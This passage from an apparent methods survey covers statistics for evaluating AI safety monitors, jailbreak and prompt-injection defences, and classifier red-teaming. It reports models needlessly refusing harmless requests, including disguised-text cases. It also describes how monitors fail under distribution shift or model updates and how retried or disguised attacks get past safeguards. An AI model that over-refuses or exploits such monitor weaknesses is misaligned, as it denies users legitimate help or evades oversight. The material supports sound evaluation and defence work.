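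Gao uses this arithmetic to decide whether a monitor has enough calibration data (items set aside for choosing the threshold) to have a threshold at all. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that at most a share α of harmless items will set off the alarm. The strictest threshold the data can supply is the highest score among m harmless calibration items. Let s be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless items exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m calibration items happened to score below s, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring this to be at most 0.05 gives

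m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

For a 5% limit, that is 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the operator needs 59 items. The last column of the table gives the number needed to use the second-highest score instead, which allows one false alarm in the calibration data.

| Limit on false positive rate | Minimum harmless items | Minimum if one of them sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
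| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These are minimums for having any threshold, and a threshold based on so few items may be much stricter than necessary. Even with more data, the guarantee lowers recall somewhat. The 10% setting for Gao's refusal probe was a guaranteed threshold of this kind, based on 372 harmless calibration requests, and it caught 77.8% of refusals. Setting the threshold so that 10% of those requests exceeded it caught 81.3%, but the actual false positive rate was 11.4%.

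Measuring a low rate precisely takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. If a guard flags 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. Two guards that each flag 1% of messages in such a test could have true rates that differ by a factor of three.

Gao's fourth test had too little data to set a threshold. The monitor predicted when an AI agent working in a web browser would fail its task, and it ranked cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.874. But it had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. Under the rules Gao had fixed in advance, the monitor abstained, meaning its threshold was infinite and it never raised an alarm. Its false positive rate was therefore zero, which would look perfect in a table of false alarm rates, but its recall was also zero. Gao printed dashes in place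 of both numbers.

### Calibration data that doesn't match the traffic

The minimums above assume that future harmless items come from the same population as the calibration items. This assumption seems to have failed in another of Gao's tests, on the AgentDojo benchmark for prompt injection. The monitors had 100 harmless calibration cases, enough for both a 5% and a 10% limit on false alarms. At the threshold meant for 10%, the monitor that used the model's activations wrongly flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7%), and the one that combined activations with text flagged 15 (20.0%).

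If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%, even allowing for chance in setting the threshold. There may have been so many false alarms because the two sets used different user tasks. The false positive rate can also be much higher for one kind of task than it is overall. At the 5% setting, a text-based monitor had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving Slack, although the Slack rate was based on only two false alarms.

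More sophisticated calibration still assumes that deployment traffic resembles the calibration data. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies conformal prediction, which can guarantee a false positive rate without assuming any particular score distribution. The guarantee still requires the calibration and deployment items to be exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could tell the two groups apart if they were shuffled together.

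*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) reports this problem in a classifier that looks for malicious instructions spreading between AI agents by checking whether an agent's reply copies text it has retrieved. Xiao calibrated the classifier separately for two language models, using 192 legitimate replies from each, and got no false alarms. The rule of three would put the true false-alarm rate for each model below 1.6%. When Xiao then tried the same kinds of request with new wording and document formats, the classifier flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model (8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (36%).

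The 192 calibration replies weren't independent, which is part of the problem. They came from 24 request templates with eight documents each. Counting each template once raises the upper limit to about 12%, which could explain the first result but not the second.

Curated test prompts can be a poor guide to what real users write. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on 200 curated harmless instructions, aiming for a 5% false positive rate, and applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The false positive rate on those prompts exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model. For one detector it ranged from 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. Even with a sample as small as 200, chance alone would rarely push the true rate above about 9%.

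This also makes comparisons of recall unfair. With Llama 2, that detector had a false positive rate of 24% and a simple linear probe had a rate of 20%, although both thresholds were meant to give 5%. In a table of recall "at 5%", the detector that exceeded the limit by more would have an advantage. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, false positive rates came closer to the target, but some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of certain types.

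The largest overshoot comes from *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), which tested safety probes on models that process images and text. On a different kind of input, a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless items flagged up to 79% of them. Recalibrating on harmless items from the new data brought the average rate back to about 5%, but average recall was then only 13% for one model family and 7% for the other. No threshold would have made these probes useful on the new data at that false positive rate.

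### Updating the model behind a frozen threshold

A threshold can stop working even if the traffic stays the same. Probes take a model's internal activations as input, so the same prompt can get a different score after a company updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* for 16 public updates to open models with up to 9 billion parameters.

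For each update, they trained a probe to recognise harmful prompts using the old model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. To reduce the influence of any one calibration sample, they redrew the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each, making 18 comparisons in total. Four of them were:

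| Update | Change in false positive rate | Recall, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat version | × 17 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base versions | × 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of chat training | × 1.06 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

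In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple in the table is 17 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratio over the 1,000 splits. In the last row, the rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, but the probe missed far more harmful prompts.

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 comparisons. Shire and Kim also tried a published rule that uses AUROC to detect outdated probes, and it flagged none of the 18. We would expect this if an update mainly shifts the scores up or down, because adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. Updates also changed how spread out the scores were. In the second half of the study, changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores explained the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, which included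 several layers of each model.

How often this happens is less clear. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, which mostly involved turning a base model into a chat model. In the second nine, which mostly involved chat models given further training, it doubled in two and more than halved in one. Shire and Kim point out that the two groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

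The first update in the table made the probe look much better on recall, but only because the probe was now flagging far more prompts of every kind. After Shire and Kim reset the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts again, recall was 35%, slightly worse than the 40% before the update. A probe on a different layer of the same model went from flagging 5% to 48% of 250 safe prompts written to sound dangerous.

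To correct the threshold, an operator can run stored harmless prompts through the new model, count how many score above the old threshold and set a new one if necessary. This takes little effort and no new labels. In the first nine comparisons, it brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. The stored prompts still have to resemble current traffic, for the reasons above.

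### Putting an interval on a difference

Noise can also change a ranking. When two metrics rank two systems differently, there may be a real trade-off, with one system making fewer misses and the other fewer false alarms. Or the systems may be about equally good, with small random differences favouring a different one on each metric. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can compute confidence intervals for the differences in recall and false positive rate. If both intervals exclude zero and each system does better on one of the two rates, the trade-off is probably real.

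When both systems have seen the same items, only the items they disagree on affect the difference. Suppose there are n harmful messages, of which x are caught only by System X and y only by System Y. Then

Difference in recall = (x − y) / n

Standard error = √(x + y − (x − y)² / n) / n

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The same formula works for false positive rates if n, x and y count harmless messages. Suppose X catches 150 of 200 harmful messages and Y catches 140, so their recalls are 75% and 70%. The interval depends on how much their catches overlap:

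| | Caught only by X | Caught only by Y | 95% interval for X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less overlap | 20 | 10 | −0.3 to 10.3 points |
| More overlap | 12 | 2 | 1.4 to 8.6 points |
| Overlap ignored | unknown | unknown | −3.7 to 13.7 points |

With more overlap, X is clearly ahead, but the two could be equally good if there is less. A reader who sees only the two recalls can't tell which is true, so evaluators should publish the number of disagreements. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever possible, because systems tend to do badly on the same items and pairing therefore narrows the interval without more data. HiveTrace's leaderboard of guard models gives neither intervals nor sample sizes, and HiveTrace warns in its methodology notes that small differences in rank may not be statistically significant.

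The formula is less reliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends a Bayesian method instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a simpler correction, the Bonett-Price interval, which is calculated after adding 1 to x, 1 to y and 2 to n. For the two overlap cases above, the corrected intervals are −0.5 to 10.4 points and 1.1 to 8.8 points.

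Another option is McNemar's test, which the software package *evalci* (2026) includes. It calculates the probability that a fair coin would split the disagreements at least as unevenly as observed. For a split of 12 to 2, that probability is 1.3%.

For F1 and other metrics with no simple formula for a confidence interval, the evaluator can bootstrap by drawing thousands of new samples from the test items with replacement. The evaluator then recalculates both metrics for both systems in each sample and finds the share of samples in which the winner changes. If the items come in groups, such as variations on one template, drawing whole groups is better. The evaluator should also redraw the calibration items and reset the threshold each time, because otherwise the interval leaves out any error in the threshold.

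### Which ranking flips are more than noise

In the 14-model test, Qwen Guard ranked first on recall and Nemotron on accuracy. The test had over 79,000 prompts, so sampling noise doesn't explain why the top model changed with the metric. Even without pairing the two models' results, Qwen Guard's recall was 6.7 ± 0.5 points higher and its false positive rate was 14.8 ± 0.7 points higher. But these margins account only for the choice of prompts, not for the choice of threshold between safe and unsafe, and moving that threshold changed which model had the best F1.

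The change in ranking between RoBERTa and DeBERTa on Akinrele and Gowda's smallest test is much less certain and may be noise. RoBERTa leads on macro-F1 by less than one standard error. DeBERTa leads by 19 points on recall at a 1% false positive rate, but with only three splits of the data, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about −5 to 44 points.

A lead can also be clear at one false positive limit and uncertain at another. In Gao's test on high-stakes messages, adding activations raised recall by 26 points at the 5% limit, with an interval from 15 to 43 points. At the 10% limit, the gain was 8 points, with an interval from −2 to 22.

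Several probes were nearly tied at the top of Kramár and colleagues' ranking of cyberattack detectors. The team trained most probe designs from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. To see how much luck this involved, they simulated repeating the process by resampling from the 100 runs. The probe they selected for further experiments beat the linear probes in every comparison, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51% of comparisons and a close variant of itself in 48%. The results therefore support preferring the newer designs to linear probes, but they don't show which of the top three is best.

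This resampling varies the training runs but not the test prompts. For the prompted Gemini models, which involved no training, Kramár and colleagues calculated the uncertainty from the number of test prompts instead. Neither calculation includes both kinds of noise, so comparing a probe's interval with Gemini 2.5 Flash's understates the uncertainty.

Flash's first place, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also uncertain. Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 2.4%, and Pro's 2.21% falls within that interval. The interval is based on the published error rates and sample sizes, except that the sizes of the two sets of harmless security questions were inferred from the percentages. A paired calculation might separate the two models better, but it would need their answers to each prompt.

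More than half the variance behind Flash's interval comes from one small, heavily weighted test set, where Flash flagged 6 of 812 long harmless prompts. If Flash had flagged four more, Pro would have ranked first.

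## What is counted: messages, tasks, users or attack attempts

A monitor with a 5% false positive rate interrupts 5% of an agent's harmless tasks if it checks each task once, but it could interrupt 40% of them if it checks ten steps in each. Most of the results so far count each prompt or reply as one item, but agents work through many steps, users send many messages, and attackers can try again after a refusal. The rates of false positives and false negatives can therefore be very different when the evaluator counts tasks, users or attackers instead.

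### False alarms per step and per task

Suppose a monitor checks every step of a task, and each harmless step has a probability p of causing a false alarm. If the steps are independent, a harmless task with n steps gets through without a false alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

Share of harmless tasks with a false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao gives the results for a 5% rate per step. The 1% row comes from the same formula.

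| False positive rate per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |

Steps in the same task usually aren't independent. If one step of a harmless security audit looks suspicious, the next one probably does too. If each of n steps has a false-alarm rate of p, and we assume nothing about how the steps depend on each other, the share of tasks with a false alarm can be anywhere from p to np (capped at 100%). For ten steps at 5% each, the range is 5% to 50%.

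Two monitors with the same false positive rate per step, and even the same AUROC, can interrupt very different shares of tasks. A thousand harmless tasks with ten steps each have 10,000 steps, so a 5% false positive rate means 500 false alarms. A monitor that raises them on every step of 50 tasks interrupts 5% of tasks, while one that flags a single step in each of 500 tasks interrupts 50%.

The right unit depends on what happens after an alarm. If the alarm stops the task, the second monitor stops ten times as many tasks as the first. If a reviewer reads each flagged step separately, the workload is 500 steps with either monitor.

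Counting false alarms by task instead of by step can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose every task is harmless and has ten steps. The first monitor flags every step in 5% of tasks and nothing in the rest, so its false alarm rate is 5% by either count. The second flags 2% of steps, independently of each other, so it flags at least one step in about 18% of tasks. The second monitor looks better per step but worse per task.

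A per-message error rate also doesn't show how errors are spread across users. If a filter wrongly blocks 500 of a million messages, the rate is 0.05% whether it blocked 500 people once each or ten researchers 50 times each. In the second case, the researchers might well stop using the product.

Recall changes with the unit too, because a task with several harmful steps gives the monitor several chances to catch it. A monitor that catches 30% of harmful steps would catch 83% of tasks with five such steps, if the steps were independent. But a catch can come too late to help much, as when an agent sends out private data at the first harmful step and the monitor raises an alarm only at the fifth.

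An operator who wants to interrupt at most 5% of harmless ten-step tasks could limit the false-alarm rate to 0.5% per step. This works however the steps depend on each other, but if false alarms cluster in the same tasks, it is stricter than necessary and lowers recall. It is usually better to give each harmless task the score of its most suspicious step and set the threshold on those scores, as Gao does. The minimum sample sizes for a threshold then apply to tasks, so a hundred harmless tasks with ten steps each count as 100 calibration items, not 1,000.

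### Attackers who try again

Misses add up in the same way when an attacker can retry. Suppose Defence A fails on 1% of attempts, whatever the request, while Defence B always fails on 5% of requests and never on the rest. The table shows the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer.

| Attempts at each request | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% |
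| 6 | 5.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |

A looks five times as good as B on one attempt, but B is ahead from the sixth attempt onwards.

Whether B is the better defence depends on how the harm is done. With 100 requests and 100 attempts at each, A gives about 100 harmful answers and B gives 500. A is therefore better when every answer does a little damage, as with scam messages, because the number of harmful answers matters more. If one answer does all the damage, as with instructions for a weapon, B is better because the share of requests that ever succeed is the better measure.

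A third option is to count a request only if every attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes this as a measure of how consistently an attack works. Under this rule, A's failure rate is practically zero after a few attempts, while B's stays at 5%.

Researchers sometimes compare success rates based on different numbers of attempts without noticing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first figure came from choosing the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the second from a single reply. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

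When 160 unmodified requests were each sent to a Llama 2 model 50 times, 83% succeeded at least once. In the study the requests came from, most of the 17 specialised attack methods had success rates below 60% on the same model, with about 50 attempts each. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of a many-attempt score may simply reflect the number of attempts.

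The average success rate on one attempt isn't enough to predict the rate after many. If request i succeeds with probability θᵢ on each independent attempt, then

Attack success rate after N attempts = average over requests of 1 − (1 − θᵢ)ᴺ

so the result depends on how the probabilities are spread across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they tested Llama 2 with different settings for the randomness of its replies. The one-attempt average stayed at around 20% for all but the most random settings, while the success rate over 49 attempts rose. More randomness had moved some requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, and 49 attempts make a small chance count.

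*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to predict the results of many attempts from the results of a few. It assumes that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α describes how many requests have probabilities close to zero. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000. The share falls faster when α is larger, although one passage in the paper states the reverse.

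From 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate straight into the formula above gave an average error of 12 points. This simpler method assumes that a request will always fail if all 100 attempts failed.

A judge's mistakes also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts, the same rate as Defence A. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) had a model answer 50 unmodified requests 100 times each. A judge that looked for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. Two other automated judges found successes for 80% and 50% of requests, and manual inspection found them for about 42%.

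### How often the order of defences changes

The ranking of attack methods can change as the number of attempts increases. Feng and colleagues found that one method of attacking GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other method.

For defences, the evidence for reversals is much weaker. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods of training a model to refuse, and measures the share of requests that attackers break within 1,200 to 7,200 attempts:

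| Training method | Llama 2 7B, 1,200 attempts | Llama 2 7B, 7,200 attempts | Gemma 2 2B, 1,200 attempts | Gemma 2 2B, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 91.4% | 98% | 73.9% | 82% |
| RT | 40.7% | 58% | 7.8% | 12% |
| CAT | 17.3% | 22% | 32.9% | 48% |
| LAT | 9.6% | 20% | 6.0% | 10% |
| DeepRefusal | 11.7% | 24% | 1.3% | 8% |
| The paper's own method | 8.4% | 14% | 7.5% | 12% |

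On Llama 2, DeepRefusal is ahead of CAT at 1,200 attempts and behind it at 7,200. All the rates at 7,200 attempts are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of 50 requests, so the gap between the two there is probably a single request. The rest of the order is the same at both counts, apart from a tie on Gemma 2. The choice of model affects the order much more than the number of attempts does. DeepRefusal is the best method on Gemma 2 and second worst on Llama 2 at 7,200 attempts. But the comparison starts at 1,200 attempts, so it can't show whether the order changes between one attempt and 1,200, where Defences A and B changed places.

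Allowing more attempts can also nearly erase the difference between defences. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates how often prompt injections work against agents. With one attempt, attackers succeed 51% of the time against an undefended model and 45% of the time against one with a protective instruction in its prompt. With ten attempts, the figures are 99.8% and 99.5%. The protective instruction still ranks first, but a 0.3-point difference is too small to be a reason for choosing it. The six-point gap at one attempt is also uncertain, because each of the two estimates has a 95% interval about 30 points wide.

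*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran attack campaigns of 500 rounds, with each attack adapting to earlier results. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A test that stopped at 200 rounds would not have shown the collapse or much of the filter's advantage.

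The unit also affects how much we can conclude from the filter's perfect record. If the 15,000 attacks were independent, the rule of three would put the filter's true failure rate below 0.02% per attack. But 15,000 attacks are equivalent to only 30 campaigns of 500 rounds, and with no failures in 30 independent campaigns, up to about 10% of campaigns could still succeed.

Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, much as retries do. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents and measured how often they did something the task's rules prohibited. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 18% when the conversation stopped after one turn, and from 2% to 58% over full conversations, which averaged about 15 turns. No pair of models reversed order, although several that tied after one turn had different failure rates over full conversations.

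Repeating the whole conversation also exposed more failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of test cases when each was run once, and failed at least once in 8% when each was run five times. For GPT-4o, the figures were 23% and 42%. If runs were independent and every case had the same chance of failure, the five-run figures would have been 14% and 73%, so some cases must be much riskier than others.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern over more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the figure for 100 attempts would be 99%. Real systems seem to lie somewhere between A, which is equally vulnerable everywhere, and B, whose weaknesses are all in one place. An operator can't tell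 from a one-attempt score which of the two a system is closer to.

Developers report different measures, so their results often can't be compared. In a 2026 comparison of safety documents, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark results for Gemini 3.

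Two sets of results rank the same three models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average attack success rates per attempt of 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. Asif and colleagues tested full conversations and found that Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 2%, followed by Luna at 5% and Terra at 8%. The attacks and tasks differed as well as the unit of counting, so the unit may have nothing to do with the change in order. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing several numbers of attempts before the test and reporting both the success rate per attempt and the cumulative rate at each number.

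### Anthropic's four classifier systems

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

- **Last generation:** one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply on its own.
- **Exchange classifier:** a single classifier reads the reply together with the prompt.
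- **Two-stage cascade:** a small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one.
- **Production grade:** a probe does the first check and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a classifier's.

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to get answers to eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that did this for all eight counted as a universal jailbreak. The best value in each row is in bold, except for discovery times, where the published figures measure different things.

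| | Last generation | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Production grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | **0.0051** |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% | **0.036%** | 0.050% |
| Compute, relative to last generation | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | **3.5%** |
| Universal jailbreaks found by paid red-teamers | 4 | 1 | **0** | **0** |
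| Discovery time | 27 hours (mean of the four universal jailbreaks) | 100 hours (the universal jailbreak) | 33 hours (mean of all vulnerabilities) | 30 hours (the only vulnerability) |

The production-grade system is best on vulnerabilities and compute, but the two-stage cascade refuses fewer requests. Both systems beat the previous generation in each of the first four rows.

Which system comes first on discovery time depends on the statistic the evaluator picks. The production-grade system has the longest minimum time, at 30 hours, but the exchange classifier has the longest mean. Red-teamers found two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. One took 100 hours and the other must have taken less than 30, since the production-grade system has the longer minimum, so the exchange classifier's mean was between 50 and 65 hours. The production-grade system's mean is also slightly shorter than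 the two-stage cascade's. A minimum tends to fall as red-teamers find more vulnerabilities, which favours a system where they found only one. All these times are the red-teamers' own estimates.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the new system dramatically reduces refusals compared with the previous generation. They compare its 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured for an earlier system. The same 0.05% can also look like a modest improvement or a step backwards:

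| Baseline | Refusals on real traffic | Production grade's 0.05% is |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues' system | 0.38% | 87% lower |
| Last generation, as rebuilt for the new comparison | 0.073% | 32% lower |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 32% higher |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 39% higher |

The 0.073% baseline seems fairer than the 0.38% one because it comes from the same series of systems. Sharma and colleagues used different classifiers, which targeted only chemical weapons, and their 0.38% is the increase in refusals on Claude.ai when they added those classifiers. Even within the series, the traffic came from different periods, and the production-grade figure comes from a month-long trial in which the system ran alongside the live one.

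The claimed savings in compute also depend on the baseline, though the newest, production-grade system uses less compute than all three baselines. It uses about 40 times less than the exchange classifier, which is the comparison in the abstract, about 29 times less than the previous generation, and 8 times less than the two-stage cascade.

A refusal rate isn't a false positive rate, because some of the refused requests may be harmful. If the system refused five requests in every 10,000 and one of those five was harmful, a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

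The rate is also per query, not per user. If refusals were independent, someone who sent 1,000 messages would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal at a rate of 0.05%, and a 30% chance at 0.036%. In practice, scientists probably receive most of the refusals. In an earlier test, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

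### How much of the order the counts support

The vulnerability rates come from only 21 vulnerabilities. A test with 198,000 queries doesn't sound small, but it produced one vulnerability. These 95% intervals treat vulnerabilities as rare, independent events:

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
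| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The counts provide almost no evidence about the order of the three newer systems. One more vulnerability would raise the production-grade system's rate to 0.0101 and move it from first place to third. If the published rates for that system and the two-stage cascade were exactly right, a test would need about 8 million queries per system to have an 80% chance of showing a clear difference between them.

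Even the gap between the newest and oldest systems could be chance. If both had the same true rate, the production-grade system would still have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. Equal rates would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer systems about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that the newer designs are more robust as a group, although grouping them after seeing the counts weakens that evidence.

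The intervals are probably too narrow, because red-team queries aren't independent. One person may send thousands while refining a single attack. Someone who automates this and sends many hopeless queries lowers the vulnerability rate without making the system safer. Measuring vulnerabilities per red-teamer or per hour of work would avoid that problem, but the counts would still be small. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in the production-grade system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

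The number of queries also depends partly on the system under test. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the programme for other purposes. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, so more users exceed the 5% threshold, which adds queries to the denominator and lowers the vulnerability rate.

Anthropic also changed the programme before testing the two newest systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers test questions and marking schemes, stopped limiting their access through API credits, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. Some of these changes probably made vulnerabilities easier to find, while free access may have increased the number of queries per vulnerability. The classifiers also guarded different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this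 to matter little for the first two systems, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

An operator choosing between the two newest systems can be confident that the production-grade one needs about an eighth as much compute as the other. According to the published rates, it also refuses about 14 more requests per 100,000. The red-team results aren't enough to tell which of the two is harder to break.

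The counts of universal jailbreaks have the same weakness. If the production-grade system were as vulnerable as the last generation, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of red-teamers finding none in 198,000 queries. The zero for the two-stage cascade looks more convincing, because the chance of finding none in 569,000 queries at the last generation's rate is only about 4%. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

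## Comparing refusal and training methods: blocked harm, needless refusals and judge error

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible score. Attack tests usually contain only harmful requests, so they can't distinguish this model from one that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. To tell them apart, an evaluator also needs the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, or the refusal method's false positive rate.

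Some needless refusals are silly. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process (a running program) on the grounds that it could not help anyone harm a living being.

### What attack tests leave out

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. They sent each request once in plain text and once disguised, with its letters swapped for lookalike characters. Attackers use such disguises to get past safety training, and researchers normally test these disguises only on harmful requests.

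| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmless refused, plain | Harmful refused, disguised | Harmless refused, disguised | Gap, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

Llama refuses more disguised harmful requests than any other model, so an ordinary attack test would rank it first. But it refuses just as many harmless ones. When the models are ranked by the gap between the two refusal rates, which gives the same order as balanced accuracy, Llama comes last and Qwen moves from joint last to first.

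Llama seems to react mainly to the format. The disguised requests came inside a template stating that the text was encoded. Putting the same template around ordinary text raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests from 10% to 83%.

A developer might not mind this, because few honest users write in lookalike characters. The team takes no position on whether refusing all such text is right. But a simple filter that blocked lookalike characters would do equally well on the attack test, so the 99% result is no evidence that Llama can recognise a disguised harmful request.

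The same problem affects comparisons of training methods. Tülu's developers published the model as it stood after each of three stages of training, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested all three:

| Training stage | Harmful refused, plain | Harmless refused, plain | Harmful refused, disguised | Harmless refused, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 100% | 45% | 99% | 79% |
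| Learning from preferred answers | 96% | 17% | 90% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning | 96% | 16% | 94% | 48% |

If we count only refusals of harmful requests, the first-stage model is the safest and later training made it slightly less safe. But the first-stage model also refuses almost half of plain harmless requests. From the first stage to the last, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless disguised requests grew by 26 percentage points (95% interval 14 to 38). Refusals of disguised harmful requests fell by only five points, which could be due to chance.

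### Whether safer models refuse more

In 2024, Cui, Chiang and colleagues introduced OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that look harmful. They reported a strong correlation across models between safety and over-refusal, meaning that models that blocked more harm also tended to refuse more harmless requests. This early evidence suggested that one rate would give a fair idea of the other.

Al Hasan and Biswas later measured over-refusal and harmful compliance (the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer) on 21 open models and found almost no relationship between them. On OR-Bench, the correlation was −0.03. They conclude that a model's over-refusal rate is essentially no help in predicting how easily attackers can misuse it.

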